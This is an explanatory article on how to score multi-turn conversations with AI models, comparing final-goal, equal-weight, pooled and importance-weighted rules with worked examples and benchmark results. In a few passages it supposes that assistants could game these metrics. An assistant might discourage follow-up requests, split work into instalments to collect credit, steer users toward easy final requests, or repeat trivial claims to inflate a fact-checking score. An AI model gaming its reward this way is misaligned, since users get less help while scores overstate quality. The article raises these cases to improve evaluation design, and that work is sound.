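A carelessly written script can hide such mistakes, though. In an IntentFlux test with agents that use tools, changes during the conversation lowered the score by 0.103. The loss disappeared when the simulated user restated the full final request at the end, because the agents could then rely on the last message instead of working out which earlier requirements still applied.

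Wu and colleagues instead had coding agents read the entire history before starting work. They tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on five tasks, and an agent succeeded only if its program passed every test of the final requirements. The success rate was 78.8% when one message stated those requirements directly and averaged 78.7% across histories that repeated, split, replaced or cancelled some requirements. The rate may have stayed nearly the same because the agents had no earlier work of their own to mislead them, but the tasks and models also differ from those in the other benchmarks.

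The average was stable, but agents were inconsistent in some individual cases. In 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the four equivalent histories. Some of these failures would happen by chance, since the agent had four more opportunities to fail in each case.

### Earlier tasks that go ungraded

The rule is harder to defend for a function switch, because someone who asks for a restaurant and then wants to book a table there had a use for the first answer. In the benchmark from Tack and colleagues, only the last task affects the score. They list as a limitation that their verifier is exact only at the final turn.

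Tack and colleagues' formal model includes a reward at every turn, but their benchmark computes only the last one because correct answers for all the intermediate turns would be very expensive to collect. They argue that the final outcome reflects what happened earlier. This is true when the booking depends on finding the right restaurant. But an assistant can also do an earlier task badly and still complete the last one, or do the earlier task well and then fail.

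In Tack and colleagues' software results, GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% in conversations with function switches and no other changes. They report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their allowance of tool calls. The zero means that GPT 5.1 never solved the final problem, though it may have completed many of the earlier tasks or none of them.

Training can have the same gap. Chen and colleagues used Intent-Eval's approach to train four models to follow the requirements still in effect, and average accuracy rose by 10.81 points. The models' earlier replies stayed in the conversation, but the training signal came only from the final answer. The accuracy figure also covers only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether the earlier replies became more or less useful.

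Grading only the last task makes more sense when the earlier tasks prepare for it. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena, which tests agents on tasks spread over several sessions. In web search and in formal reasoning in maths and physics, an agent succeeds if it gets the last subtask right. In the search tasks, each query adds a condition, and the final answer must satisfy all of them. In the reasoning tasks, the last question is about the main result of a research paper, and the earlier questions cover the steps leading to it.

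MemoryArena also reports a progress score, the average share of subtasks that the agent completed, and the two measures can rank systems differently. The paper tested the same agent with different systems for retrieving what it had found in earlier sessions. With BM25, a standard keyword-search method, the agent got the last search right in 28% of tasks but completed only 9% of the subtasks. With MemoRAG, which condenses what it stores, the figures were 22% and 21%. Early queries contain fewer clues, which may be why the agent with BM25 did better at the end than along the way. On these figures, BM25 is the better choice for someone who needs only the final answer, and MemoRAG for someone who uses each answer as it arrives.

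When the tasks are unrelated, grading only the last one makes little sense. If the friend never writes and the office worker's conversation ends with the email, she wants both the Lisbon itinerary and the email, and a different assistant scores higher under each version of the rule.

| Scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip moves to Porto: last goal | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Trip moves to Porto: still-wanted goals | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
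| Trip stays in Lisbon: last goal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Trip stays in Lisbon: still-wanted goals | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the trip stays in Lisbon, the last-goal version ranks C first because of one slightly better email. A's complete itinerary, which she will use, adds nothing to A's score. If she had asked for the email first and the itinerary second, A would have scored 1 for the same work.

A revision is different because the old and new requests are alternatives. The office worker is taking one trip, so once she chooses Porto, a Lisbon plan is no use to her. This is even clearer in InterruptBench's corrections, where the first request was a mistake and nobody wanted its result. In a series of separate tasks, each result stays useful after the user moves on, and the last request may come last only because the user thought of it last.

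*AgentChangeBench* treats customer service as a series of this kind. In one example, a customer proves her identity, reviews her transactions and then disputes a charge. The benchmark grades communication, actions and compliance with the company's rules over the whole conversation. A last-goal score would cover only the dispute. Proving her identity was perhaps just a step towards the dispute, but she may have wanted to see her transactions for their own sake.

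### How often users replace a goal

Whether this weakness matters in practice depends on how often real users replace a goal rather than add another. The available data suggest that adding is much more common.

In *ThoughtTrace*, over a thousand people brought their own tasks to a chatbot. Of their messages, 57.0% extended or built on the previous task and 12.5% were completely new requests. Only 2.9% tried the previous task again or revised it, and 2.3% asked for a variation. Participants worked on each task separately and could open a new chat at any time, which probably limited the number of new requests within a conversation.

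WildChat has more of both. Jin and colleagues classified 40% of messages as new requests and about 31% as further attempts at an earlier request. One of their examples of a new request is a second translation into Viennese. The user presumably wanted both translations, and a last-goal score would ignore the first.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of user turns in real conversations made sense without any of the earlier ones. They also read 50 conversations by hand and found three common patterns: users asked several questions about one text, asked a series of loosely related questions, or kept refining a single piece of work. Scoring only the last goal suits the refining pattern best, but even there the final message may ask for only a small adjustment. Judging a long collaboration by that adjustment would miss most of what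 the user wanted.

Coding sessions give a more direct estimate of how often users change goals. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort developers' sessions with coding agents by the user's behaviour. "Mind changers", who changed goals partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrected the agent's work without changing goals. Each session received only one label, so a nitpicker who changed goals once would not be counted as a mind changer.

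None of these categories matches replaced goals exactly. Still, conversations with six scripted changes are probably much harder to follow than most real ones. They can test whether an assistant drops an outdated requirement, but they give little reason to ignore earlier tasks when scoring ordinary conversations.

### Deciding what the user still wants

The still-wanted version handles both revisions and separate tasks, so it is better for general use. Its main difficulty is that the grader has to determine which goals the user still wants.

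What the user wants at the end can be unclear even in a scripted conversation. Wu and colleagues asked two reviewers to work out the final requirements from the visible messages alone. In four histories, the user repeated part of a request, which could also mean that the user was dropping the rest. The team rewrote those histories, and both reviewers then recovered the correct requirements in all 25. In the IntentFlux audit, the intended final request was recovered for 95% of the test tasks. A grader working from real transcripts can't rewrite an ambiguous message and has no script to check against.

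Even with a perfect record of what the user still wants, the rule leaves out useful evidence. For example, B's failure to write any Lisbon itinerary would matter to a company choosing an assistant for its next thousand users. The rule also doesn't penalize failures that made the user give up, and it gives assistants a reason to steer users towards final requests that are easy to satisfy.

Trip+ keeps this evidence by grading each turn against what the traveller wanted at that point. It maintains a hidden list of requirements, adding new ones and removing those the traveller has revised or cancelled. Under this method, A would get full credit for writing the Lisbon plan and none for sending it again after the move to Porto. The method needs a correct target for every turn, which Trip+ has because its team specified the traveller's wishes before writing the messages.

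For real transcripts, a less demanding approach is to apply the final-only rule within each task. The grader judges the trip and the email separately, each by the last version of what the user wanted from it. Later revisions override earlier ones, but moving on to a new task doesn't erase the old one. In the Lisbon conversation, this gives the same scores as the still-wanted version. The results differ when a user withdraws a whole task, such as an email she no longer needs because her office will be closed. The grader then has to decide whether work on that task should still count.

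## Counting every goal equally

A grader who counts every goal equally does not have to make that decision. The email stays in the score whether or not the office worker still needs it, and so does the Lisbon itinerary she replaced. In a conversation with n goals, each goal counts for 1/n of the score.

Counting every goal equally also means the grader doesn't have to judge how much each one matters, which is often guesswork. The office worker never said whether the email mattered more to her than the trip. Without the Friday off she has no long weekend, but she could have written the email herself in two minutes. A language model may not judge this reliably either. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue against equal weights in *Not All Criteria Matter*, but they cite evidence that models rate text inconsistently and show anchoring effects (one rating pulls the others towards it) when they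 judge several attributes together.

Counting every goal equally also includes every request in the score. Scoring only the opening request or only the last goal gave the email no weight in the Lisbon conversation, so an assistant could have insulted her manager without lowering its score. The order of the requests also no longer matters.

Anyone with the list of verdicts can also easily check the result by repeating the division. Piskala and colleagues report that in a sample of conversations, AIDA met 1,488 of 1,915 goals, or 77.7%. An employee who disputes one verdict can see that changing it would move the rate by about 0.05 percentage points.

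In the Lisbon conversation, C averages 0.6, A 0.5 and B 0.467. A came first on the opening request and B on the final goal, so each of the three rules gives a different winner. Counting every goal equally makes sense for a company that wants an assistant that never lets a user down completely. It is harder to defend to the office worker, who is only going to Porto, because B's missing Lisbon plan lowers its score as much as a missing Porto plan would.

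### The main variants

The average is the most familiar way to count goals equally. DeepEval, a tool for testing assistants, divides the number of user intentions the assistant satisfied by the total number. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same ratio for drivers' requests. In one example, a driver asks for a route without tolls or highways and later for stops at a park and a pharmacy. The assistant keeps suggesting the same highway. After eight turns it has completed one of nine targets, which gives a ratio of 0.11.

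Negi and colleagues then average this ratio with four quality ratings, such as safety and coherent planning, and pass any conversation that scores at least 0.75. In their experiments, they weighted all five equally. A conversation with full marks on the four ratings and no completed target would therefore score 0.8 and pass, although failing every target should also lower the rating for following instructions.

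Other variants add the outcomes without dividing, or look only at the weakest goal.

| Rule | Score for one conversation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ) / n | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.6 |
| Plain sum | o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| All-pass, threshold 0.5 | 1 if every outcome is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | the lowest of o₁, o₂, …, oₙ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

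C leads in every row, but its lead depends on partial credit. If an outcome has to be 1 to pass, all three assistants fail the all-pass rule. Many graders record only whether the assistant met a goal, so the threshold affects averages too. With a threshold of 0.5, C ranks first because it meets all three goals, while A meets two and B meets one. With a threshold of 1, the same work puts C last, because it meets no goals while A and B meet one each.

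### Pooling goals or averaging conversations

A score for a whole dataset needs one more choice. The grader can average the conversations' means, or can pool the goals:

Pooled rate = (sum of the outcomes of all goals in all conversations) / (number of goals in all conversations)

Suppose one user asks only for a currency conversion. Another is moving house and asks for four things: a packing list, a letter to the landlord, a comparison of removal firms and a message to the new school. Two more assistants, D and E, each handle both conversations.

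| Assistant | Currency (1 goal) | Moving house (4 goals) | Average of the two conversations | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 met | 1 met | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| E | 0 met | 3 met | 0.375 | 0.6 |

D has the higher average, and E has the higher pooled rate. The currency conversion counts for half the score in the average but only a fifth in the pooled rate.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial assigns treatments to whole hospitals rather than single patients. According to *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, averaging over patients and averaging over hospitals answer different questions, and the answers can differ when results depend on hospital size. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* points out that weighting hospitals equally makes a patient in a small hospital count for more than one in a large hospital.

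Results can depend on the length of a conversation. In *CirrusBench*, a test built from real customer tickets at a cloud computing service, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided each ticket into checkpoints, the points where the assistant has to work out what to do next. GPT-5 resolved 58.5% of checkpoints in tickets with only one, and an average of 15.7% in tickets with five or more. Checkpoints are usually steps towards solving one problem, so an early mistake can cause failures at later checkpoints. The decline might be smaller if the goals were separate.

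Pooling suits a company that wants to know what share of all requests its assistant fulfils. An average better reflects a typical user's experience, and it has practical advantages in a live test. In *A Dirty Dozen*, a guide to misread results from Microsoft's experiments, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) prefer to compute a ratio for each user and then average the ratios, so that a few very active users can't dominate the result. Averaging over users would also be safer than averaging over conversations, because the experimenter controls how many users are in each group but not how many conversations they start.

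The choice between pooling all items and averaging within each task first matters more when some lists are long. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of long conversations, scores tasks that contain between 3 and 176 items, and averages within each task first. If it had pooled the items with equal weights, the longest task would have counted nearly 59 times as much as the shortest. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gives every conversation three requests, so both methods produce the same score.

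### The Goal Success Rate

AIDA's 77.7% is a pooled rate, which Piskala and colleagues calculate in three steps.

First they label the turns that start a new goal, much as the Alexa team did. Then they judge each turn a success or a failure. A goal succeeds only if all its turns succeed. Finally, with K goals in the whole dataset:

Goal Success Rate = (number of successful goals / K) × 100%

Three language models supply the labels, and the majority label is used. If all three labels differ, human experts decide. The models' labels differed from those of human reviewers in 13% of conversations, either on where a goal began or on whether a turn succeeded.

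The second step is strict. If the assistant gets a question wrong and then answers it correctly after the user rephrases, the goal has still failed, because the user had to make an extra effort. The request for Michael Jackson's music, which the Alexa annotation counted as a success, would be a failure here because the first song was by Johnny Cash. Piskala and colleagues also mention giving partial credit for the share of turns that succeeded, or judging a goal by its last turn. The two music turns would score 0.5 under the first alternative and 1 under the second, instead of 0.

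The success rate was 66% for goals that took two or more turns. Piskala and colleagues conclude that complex conversations carry a greater risk of failure, but part of the drop follows from the definition. If every turn had an independent 81% chance of success, only 66% of two-turn goals would succeed, even though the second turn would be no harder than the first. Users also rephrase after a bad answer, so some goals take several turns because the first reply failed.

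The rate helps the team find faults as well as track progress. The team assigns each failed goal the cause of its earliest failed turn. Of the 427 failures in the sample, 164 happened because the assistant found no relevant information and 116 because it misunderstood the request.

Treating each goal as an unbroken run of turns can distort the count. If the office worker had finished the email and then returned to the Lisbon itinerary to add a museum, the labels would have treated the museum as a separate goal, so her trip would have counted twice and the email once.

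### Scores that require every goal

Other evaluators use a similar name for a different calculation. Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator* gives a conversation 1 if the assistant achieved all the user's goals and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user asks for a flight from New York to Los Angeles to be booked. The assistant finds flights but only asks whether to book one, so the conversation scores 0. The documentation describes the lack of partial credit as deliberate.

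Arize, another maker of evaluation software, has a "completeness" test that works in much the same way. If a user asks an assistant to reset a password and update a billing address, and it only resets the password, it fails. Requests the user withdrew don't count. A wrong answer still counts as complete, so a grader would need a separate check for accuracy.

The two kinds of rate can differ widely. If every AIDA conversation had three goals, each with an independent 77.7% chance of success, the assistant would meet all three in only 47% of conversations. In ToolTurns, the best agent resolved 69.6% of requests but completed only 39.8% of conversations. Anyone comparing two products by their "goal success rate" should check how each rate was calculated.

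The all-pass rule also becomes harder to satisfy as goals are added. On CirrusBench tickets with four checkpoints, GPT-5 resolved an average of 32.9% of the checkpoints but fully solved only 19.2% of the tickets, even with two attempts. For tickets with one checkpoint, the two figures were the same.

Ye and colleagues give a good reason to accept this strictness. In professional work, one wrong amount or forgotten safety requirement can force a person to correct the whole answer. They therefore rank models by the share of requirements satisfied, weighted by importance, and use the all-pass rate to judge whether answers are usable as they stand. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses.

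In *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for the minimum rule because one failed reply can ruin the whole exchange when the turns are closely related. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest rating became the conversation's score.

Both arguments depend on the parts belonging together. A contract with one wrong figure may be useless, but a good email is still useful to someone who received a bad itinerary. In the Lisbon conversation, the minimum rule gives both A and B a score of 0, although only B planned the trip she is taking.

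### Splitting one goal into several

An average gives each goal on the list the same weight, so whoever writes the list influences the weights. Suppose an annotator records the Porto itinerary as two goals, one for each half of the weekend, and each assistant does equally well on both halves. Porto now accounts for two of the four goals, and B rises to 0.6 and ties with C. If the annotator splits Porto into three goals, B leads with 0.68. Splitting the Lisbon itinerary instead puts A ahead.

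| List of goals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.6 |
| Porto as two goals | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Porto as three goals | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Lisbon as two goals | 0.625 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

Splitting a goal into k parts with equal outcomes has the same effect as giving it a weight of k. This makes the goal count for more in the score, even if the annotator didn't mean to judge its importance.

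The same thing happens when graders check facts by splitting a text into small claims and calculating the share that a source supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split the same set of biographies in several ways and got different scores. *Core* (2024) describes how a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could exploit this by stating ten times that Biden is a human, which would get a perfect score.

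Yang and colleagues found cases in which equal weights gave the worse answer a higher score. In one, a reply that named the wrong capital of France outscored a correct one because it had a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counted as much as getting the capital right. In another, a reply earned credit three times for a single recommendation because three criteria overlapped.

Using the same list for every assistant, as recommended earlier, prevents an annotator from dividing goals differently for each one, but a shared list that splits Porto into three parts still puts B first. A stricter approach is to divide every goal into its individual requirements. The three Lisbon goals contain 14 requirements, of which C meets 8, A 7 and B 6. This keeps the original order, but the email now counts for only four fourteenths of the score instead of a third, because it has fewer requirements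 than an itinerary.

The grader could also average in stages, first combining the parts of each goal and then the goals. Splitting the Porto itinerary would then not change the score, as long as the grader recognises the parts as one itinerary. But someone still has to decide what counts as a whole goal, and annotators disagree about that.

*Core* offers a filter that keeps only claims that are informative and not repeated. A similar filter for goals would easily catch exact duplicates. Deciding which goals are informative enough to count is harder, and it requires some of the judgement about importance that equal counting was supposed to avoid.

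Yang and colleagues replace equal weights with weights calculated from a language model's comparisons of the criteria. The model compares every pair in both orders, so each round takes K(K − 1) comparisons for K criteria, or 6 for the three Lisbon goals and 182 for the 14 requirements. But the grader can reuse the weights for every assistant that answers the same request.

Asking people for weights may not remove the bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives and varied how much detail each was described in. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the weights came from overall judgements rather than from weighting each part separately.

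Splitting a goal into parts with equal outcomes doesn't affect the all-pass or minimum rule, but listing requirements as separate goals does. With a threshold of 0.5, C passes only because each itinerary's score combines failures with successes. If fitting her flight times were a separate goal, C would score 0 on it and fail.

### When good work brings more requests

The assistant can also change the number of goals. Kim and colleagues found that users often think of additions once they see what an assistant has produced. Suppose a user gets a good itinerary and then asks for a packing list, a restaurant booking and a train timetable. The assistant manages everything except the booking, so it has met three of four goals. Another assistant produces an equally good itinerary, but its user asks for nothing else, so it has met one of one.

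The first assistant averages 0.75 and the second averages 1. The plain sum reverses the order, with 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The first assistant loses on the average because its user gave it more work, even though that user got everything the other user got and two more useful things.

An extra goal raises the average only if its outcome is better than the average so far. An assistant with a perfect score cannot raise it by accepting another request, but may lower it. Later requests may also be harder. In ToolTurns, all nine models succeeded less often on each of the two follow-up requests than on the first. If a company used the average as a training reward, the assistant might learn to discourage follow-ups, for instance by no longer offering further help.

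The plain sum has the opposite fault, because it rewards an assistant for delivering its work in instalments. An assistant could write the email without mentioning cover, wait for the user to ask for that sentence, and get credit for two goals instead of one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar problem at Bing, where a bug made search results much worse but raised the number of different queries per user by over 10%, because people had to search more to find what they wanted. Unlike the query count, a sum of met goals would not reward every failed attempt.

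One remedy is to fix the number of goals before the test. ToolTurns does this with its three requests, and CirrusBench takes the number of checkpoints from the original ticket, so if a conversation breaks down early, the remaining checkpoints still count against the agent. However, such tests can't measure whether good answers encourage users to ask for more. The requests may also still differ in difficulty, since the simulated users in ToolTurns base their follow-ups on what the agent has told them.

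A company can't fix the number of goals in live use, but it can report it. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an experiment that moved a group of links higher on the MSN home page. Clicks rose by 74%, but displays rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40% and the change looked like a failure. The researchers recommend always showing both counts next to the ratio. For the two assistants above, adding "3 of 4" and "1 of 1" to the scores of 0.75 and 1 would show how many goals each score covers, although the company would no longer have a single number to optimise.

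More requests can be good or bad, so it helps to separate new goals from repeated attempts. Kohavi and colleagues wanted Bing's users to bring it more tasks and need fewer queries for each, but they had no good way to identify tasks in search logs. A grader with a list of goals can count the goals and the turns spent on each. If users bring more goals and the turns per goal stay the same, they are probably finding the assistant more useful, but if only the turns increase, they may be struggling to get the same work done.

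## Weighting goals by how much they matter to the user

Suppose two users each ask an assistant to book a flight and recommend a restaurant. The first user gets only the flight, and the second gets only a good restaurant recommendation. Weighting the goals equally gives both conversations a score of 0.5, even though the second user still has no flight. If the flight has a weight of 0.95 and the restaurant 0.05, the scores become 0.95 and 0.05, which is much closer to how the two users would judge the conversations.

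This rule uses the weighted formula, where each w is how much a goal matters to the user. It also reduces the distortion in the score when an annotator splits a goal. If an annotator lists the Porto itinerary as three goals, the three can share the weight it would have had as one goal. However, the weights are hard to determine.

### Where the weights come from

Asking the user how much each goal matters makes sense because she knows best, but people who rate things one at a time tend to call nearly everything important. Rohrer and Schmukle (2018), in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, analysed a US survey in which people rated the importance of ten areas of life from 0 to 4. Every area averaged above 3, and 97% of respondents gave family life one of the top two ratings. Dividing 100 points among the goals would force a user to choose,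 but that is a lot to ask of someone with a small request, such as writing an email.

Turning ratings into weights also requires an arbitrary choice of how to number the scale. Say a user puts the flight at the top of a five-point scale and the restaurant at the bottom. The flight gets five sixths of the weight if the scale runs from 1 to 5, but all of it if the scale runs from 0 to 4.

A grader who can't ask the user how much each goal matters has to estimate it, or have a language model do so. Yang and colleagues tested such estimates on six collections of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Equal weights picked the labelled answer 77.1% of the time on one collection and 74.0% on another. Weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly picked it 77.8% and 73.1% of the time. Weights from pairwise comparisons picked it 79.5% and 76.9% of the time, and across all six collections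 they beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The team chose two of the pairwise method's settings separately for each collection, which may have slightly inflated its results.

Pairwise comparisons show which of two items matters more, but not by how much. Yang and colleagues therefore assume a fixed ratio, for example that the more important item should get twice the weight of the other. They put these ratios in a matrix and use its principal eigenvector as the weights. If the ratios are consistent with one another, the weights reproduce them exactly. Otherwise, the weights are a compromise between the conflicting ratios.

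The choice of ratio can change whether B or C wins. Suppose a model rates Porto as more important than the email, and both as more important than Lisbon. With a ratio of 1.5, Porto gets 0.43 of the weight and C beats B by 0.6 to 0.56. With a ratio of 2, Porto gets 0.49 and B beats C by 0.62 to 0.6. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was stable for ratios of 2 and above, but they were weighting criteria for single answers, not goals in a conversation. They also warn that a model may lack the knowledge to rate importance in a specialised field such as medicine.

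In medicine, experts have set the weights in advance. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of health advice by Arora and colleagues, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, excluding 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a language model decides whether the reply to the user's last message meets each criterion, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

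In a conversation about chest pain, for example, advising the user to call an ambulance might earn 10 points, asking how long the pain has lasted might earn 4, and advising the user to wait until tomorrow might lose 8. A reply that asks how long the pain has lasted but recommends waiting scores (4 − 8) / 14, or about −0.29. The test then averages the scores of all conversations equally, however many criteria each one has, and raises a negative average to 0.

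Points set in advance hold every assistant to the same standard, but they reflect what a physician thinks is important, which may differ from what the patient cares about. A disputed verdict on a 10-point criterion also moves the score ten times as far as one on a 1-point criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The dataset doesn't show how well the physicians would agree on the points, because they judged only whether replies met the criteria.

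The exact points may not matter much when a test is large. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, also weights its criteria by professional judgement. Tripling the weight of one category at a time moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. A model that is good at one part of a banker's work is probably good at the others, so most sensible weights would give a similar order. Weights matter much more in the Lisbon conversation because A and B are good at opposite things.

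### Inferring weights from user satisfaction

A researcher can infer what matters to users from how satisfied they say they were, instead of asking them directly what matters. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed this for spoken dialogue systems. It starts by comparing two telephone services for train times. One service confirmed every detail and made fewer mistakes, but its conversations were about twice as long. It was unclear whether accuracy or speed mattered more to callers.

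Their formula is:

Performance = α·N(κ) − (w₁·N(c₁) + w₂·N(c₂) + … + wₙ·N(cₙ))

Here κ measures how often the caller and the system ended up with the right information, corrected for chance. Each c is a quantity that should be low, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Linear regression then finds the weights α and w that best predict the callers' satisfaction ratings.

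Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for sixteen callers, eight for each service. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, which together explain 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The total number of utterances drops out of the regression because most of the long conversations also had many repairs. The careful service has higher task success, 0.83 against 0.66, but it averages 27 repair utterances against 10. It therefore gets the lower performance score, −0.44 against 0.44, although with so few callers the difference isn't statistically significant.

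A grader could get weights for goals by replacing κ and the costs with the outcomes of different kinds of goals, such as bookings and emails. Each kind would have to recur across many users, so an unusual request would get no weight of its own.

The coefficients are also easy to misread. Suppose a missed flight lowers satisfaction by 3 points and happens to 1% of users, while a missed restaurant tip lowers it by 0.6 points and happens to half of them. After the scaling step, both get a coefficient of about 0.3, because the coefficient reflects how often a failure happens as well as how much it lowers satisfaction. The performance formula still penalises each missed flight heavily, since a rare failure lies many standard deviations from the mean. But a grader who used the two coefficients as weights for outcomes between 0 and 1 would wrongly treat the flight and the tip as equally important.

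PARADISE was attractive because it no longer needs satisfaction ratings once the weights are known. But Walker and colleagues caution against applying the weights to other systems or tasks. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, researchers now use PARADISE much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

### Goal Attainment Scaling

Clinicians had to combine patients' personal goals long before chatbots existed. One patient wants to climb the stairs alone and another wants to go back to work, so a standard questionnaire suits neither. In 1968 Kiresuk and Sherman published Goal Attainment Scaling for outpatient mental health services, and rehabilitation clinics later adopted it. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* describes five levels for each goal. The expected result scores 0, a better or worse one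 scores +1 or −1, and a much better or much worse one scores +2 or −2.

King's College London's *Goal attainment scaling: a practical guide* says that a patient normally has three or four goals, which can be weighted by importance, expected difficulty or both. In *Evaluating Traditional Chinese Medicine Interventions on Chronic Low Back Pain*, for example, patients rated the importance of their goals from 1 to 3 and doctors rated the difficulty. Difficulty is reasonable to consider when judging a therapist's skill, but it is less relevant to a score for users, because someone who misses a flight doesn't care how hard it was to book.

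With x for the level reached on each goal, the overall score is:

T = 50 + 10(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / √[(1 − ρ)(w₁² + … + wₙ²) + ρ(w₁ + … + wₙ)²]

The symbol ρ stands for the expected correlation between results on different goals, which clinicians usually assume is 0.3. If each goal's score has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of goals has this correlation, the square root is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. Dividing by it gives scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, if clinicians set the expected levels without bias.

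A patient gives stairs a weight of 3, cooking 2 and driving 1. She does better than expected on the stairs (+1), as expected at cooking (0) and worse than expected at driving (−1). The weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2, the squared weights add up to 14, and the square of the total weight is 36. Her score is 50 + 20 / √(0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 36), or 54.4. If her results for stairs and driving were swapped, she would score 45.6. With equal weights, she would score 50 in both cases.

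The assumed correlation affects how high a good result scores. If this patient reached +1 on all three goals, she would score 63.2. With a correlation of 0 she would score 66, because beating expectations on three unrelated goals is more unusual, and with a correlation of 1 she would score 60. But the correlation can't change the order of assistants that have the same goals and weights, since they all have the same denominator, so a weighted average would rank A, B and C the same way.

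The score also depends on the number of goals. Reaching +1 on a single goal gives 60, while reaching +1 on three equally weighted goals gives 63.7. A weighted average would be +1 in both cases.

*Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists the main criticisms of the method. Scoring is subjective, and goals can be irrelevant or too easy, so a clinician with low expectations can produce high scores. The steps between levels may also be unequal. Moving from a bed to a wheelchair may matter far more to a patient than going from a slow walk to a fast one, but the formula counts each as one step. Outcomes between 0 and 1 have the same weakness. C's itinerary scores 0.6, but a vegetarian with nowhere to eat might value it at much less.

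Some evaluators avoid the T-score. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* mentions reporting the level reached on each goal, which is easy for patients to understand but harder to analyse across a group. Evaluators can also average the levels.

### Do weights improve on a plain average?

The most direct tests come from research on quality of life. Many questionnaires ask how satisfied people are with areas such as health, work and friends, ask how important each area is, and multiply the two ratings. In 2001 Trauer and Mackinnon argued that multiplying them was undesirable and unnecessary. *Do We Need to Weight Satisfaction Scores with Importance Ratings* (Wu and Yao, 2006) summarises their reasons. Weighted scores are hard to interpret and depend on how the researcher numbers the importance scale. People also give more extreme satisfaction ratings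 to things they care about, so the ratings already reflect importance.

Trauer and Mackinnon had not tested the claim on data, so Wu and Yao did. They had 130 students in Taiwan rate 15 aspects of campus life, and compared four established weighting formulas with an unweighted total. The unweighted total correlated at 0.55 with a separate measure of life satisfaction, and the weighted totals correlated with it at between 0.53 and 0.55.

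Rohrer and Schmukle repeated the test with 5,049 American adults and found almost no difference either. The correlation with life satisfaction was 0.695 for the plain total, 0.699 with weights from each person's own importance ratings, and 0.698 with weights from the average ratings. Weights estimated by regression, again the same for everyone, did somewhat better. They reflected, for example, that family matters more than housing to people in general, and they explained 51.1% of the variation in new data, compared with 48.4% for equal weights. Letting these weights vary with each person's importance ratings added only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

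Other studies mostly agree. In *Quality of Life Domains in Breast Cancer Survivors*, satisfaction with health, friends, leisure, income, work or housing did not predict overall quality of life significantly better among patients who rated that area as more important. *The Ugandan Youth Quality of Life index* reports strong support for weighting, because statistical models of the weighted scores fitted better. But the fit differed even for models with no predictors, which suggests that the models were predicting the weighted and unweighted scores themselves, and measures of fit can't properly compare models that predict different quantities.

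Richardson and Khan (2012), in *Why are we Weighting*, give the case for weights in health questionnaires. Without them, an area of life with many questions counts for more than one with few, much as a goal counts for more when it is split into several. They gave four questionnaires to 153 members of Melbourne's Bangladeshi community. If weights corrected for such imbalances, the weighted scores should have agreed with one another better than the unweighted ones, but they didn't. Most of these people were in good health, so the test provides little evidence about serious illness.

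These results are a good reason not to spend much effort on precise personal weights, but a weaker reason to give booking a flight and suggesting a restaurant equal weight. Researchers choose areas of life that matter to almost everyone, whereas a user may ask for something vital and something trivial in the same conversation. Satisfaction ratings may also already reflect importance, but a grader who only checks whether the assistant completed each task records 0 for either failure. Rough weights, such as 3 for essential goals and 1 for minor ones, would capture most of the difference without claiming much precision.

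### When a weighted sum makes sense

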